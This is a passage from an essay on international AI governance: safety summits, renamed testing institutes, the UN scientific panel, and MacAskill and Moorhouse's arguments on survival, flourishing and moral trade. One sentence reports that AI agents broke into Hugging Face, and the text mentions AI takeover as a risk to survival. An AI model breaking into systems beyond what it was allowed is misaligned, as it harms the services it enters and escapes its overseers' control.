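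The summits led to new institutions and company commitments as well as declarations. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models around the time of Bletchley, and other countries followed. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below thresholds they would set themselves. California law now requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Legislators might have required this without Seoul, but it was easier to demand a document that most of those developers had already promised to write.

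Some of this has weakened. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of such institutes later dropped "safety" from its name too. The institutes can still test for loss of control under their new names, but that work may be harder to justify when budgets are set.

The summit texts do not seem to have satisfied people who wanted more. Seven months after the New Delhi summit, the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing. By then, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and well-known researchers had publicly warned of extinction. Those events may have increased pressure for an agreement on AI, somewhat as the Antarctic findings did for ozone, though they haven't yet led to a protocol.

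Meanwhile, the United Nations has set up a process closer to the research and meetings under the Vienna Convention. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments agreed to both without a vote. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

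The panel can summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither it nor the Global Dialogue covers military AI. Both also lack a provision like the one in the Vienna Convention that let its conference adopt binding protocols. The Dialogue can help governments understand one another, but they would have to negotiate separately to turn anything discussed there into a treaty.

The United States and China are developing their own dialogue. ORF Middle East noted in May 2026 that a channel between them would run alongside the summit series without being part of it. This would let the two leading AI powers talk without waiting for ninety other countries. But if their officials learn something useful about preventing accidents, the other countries at the summits may never hear of it.

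### Survival as the smaller part of the stakes

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks most of the possible value of the future could be lost even if a minimal agreement succeeded completely and humanity survived and kept control of AI. In *Better Futures* (2025), he calculates the future's value as survival multiplied by flourishing. Survival is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as from extinction or an AI takeover. Flourishing is how good the future would be if humanity survived, as a share of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

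MacAskill gives an illustration with an 80% chance of survival and 10% for flourishing, which makes the expected value of the future 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, and so would raising flourishing to 12.5%. Raising flourishing to 100% would add 72 percentage points, 36 times the gain from making survival certain.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 10% estimate for flourishing. Someone who would be content with a peaceful and prosperous version of today's world might put it at 80%. Making survival certain or making the surviving future perfect would then each add 16 points. MacAskill's estimate is much lower because he thinks a world without today's obvious faults could still fall far short of what is possible. Many people have no view about the best feasible future, and some would find it a strange standard for judging their own.

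People with opposed values could accept the multiplication and still disagree about every policy meant to improve flourishing. MacAskill's proposed solution is "viatopia", a condition in which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. This is a more demanding goal than survival, since it rules out permanent rule by one party or company, but it doesn't require anyone to describe utopia.

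MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that it is hard to know how to improve flourishing. He therefore claims only that flourishing and survival are comparable priorities. He also points out that a world that only just avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. A treaty that rescued such a world would leave many of the problems that had endangered it.

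Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt that people would eventually agree on what makes a future good. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, they may turn to what they ultimately want and find that it differs. Similarly, two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

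MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different moral views. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar society, while a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade could also protect beings that most people ignore. If the majority cared little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority that cared a lot could offer something in exchange for better treatment of them.

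Such bargaining is vulnerable to threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system able to prevent such threats.

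Supporters of putting survival first can reply that extinction would make this bargaining impossible, and the essay lists it as an obstacle. People who had permanently lost control to AI would also have little to offer in a trade. So someone who thinks flourishing matters far more than survival still has good reason to support a survival agreement, provided it leaves people free to bargain afterwards.

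If two governments used a survival treaty to take permanent charge of advanced AI, they could prevent extinction but also shut most of the world out of the bargaining. Concentrated power is another obstacle on the essay's list, because a small group is less likely to include people with the right moral views. Governments that agree on survival but postpone every question about sharing power and wealth until the danger has passed could also find those questions harder to settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that many people would settle for fairly little now, because a moderate amount of wealth would give them most of what they want. After AI has made them very rich, they may care mainly about aims that can absorb any amount of resources, and be much harder to satisfy.
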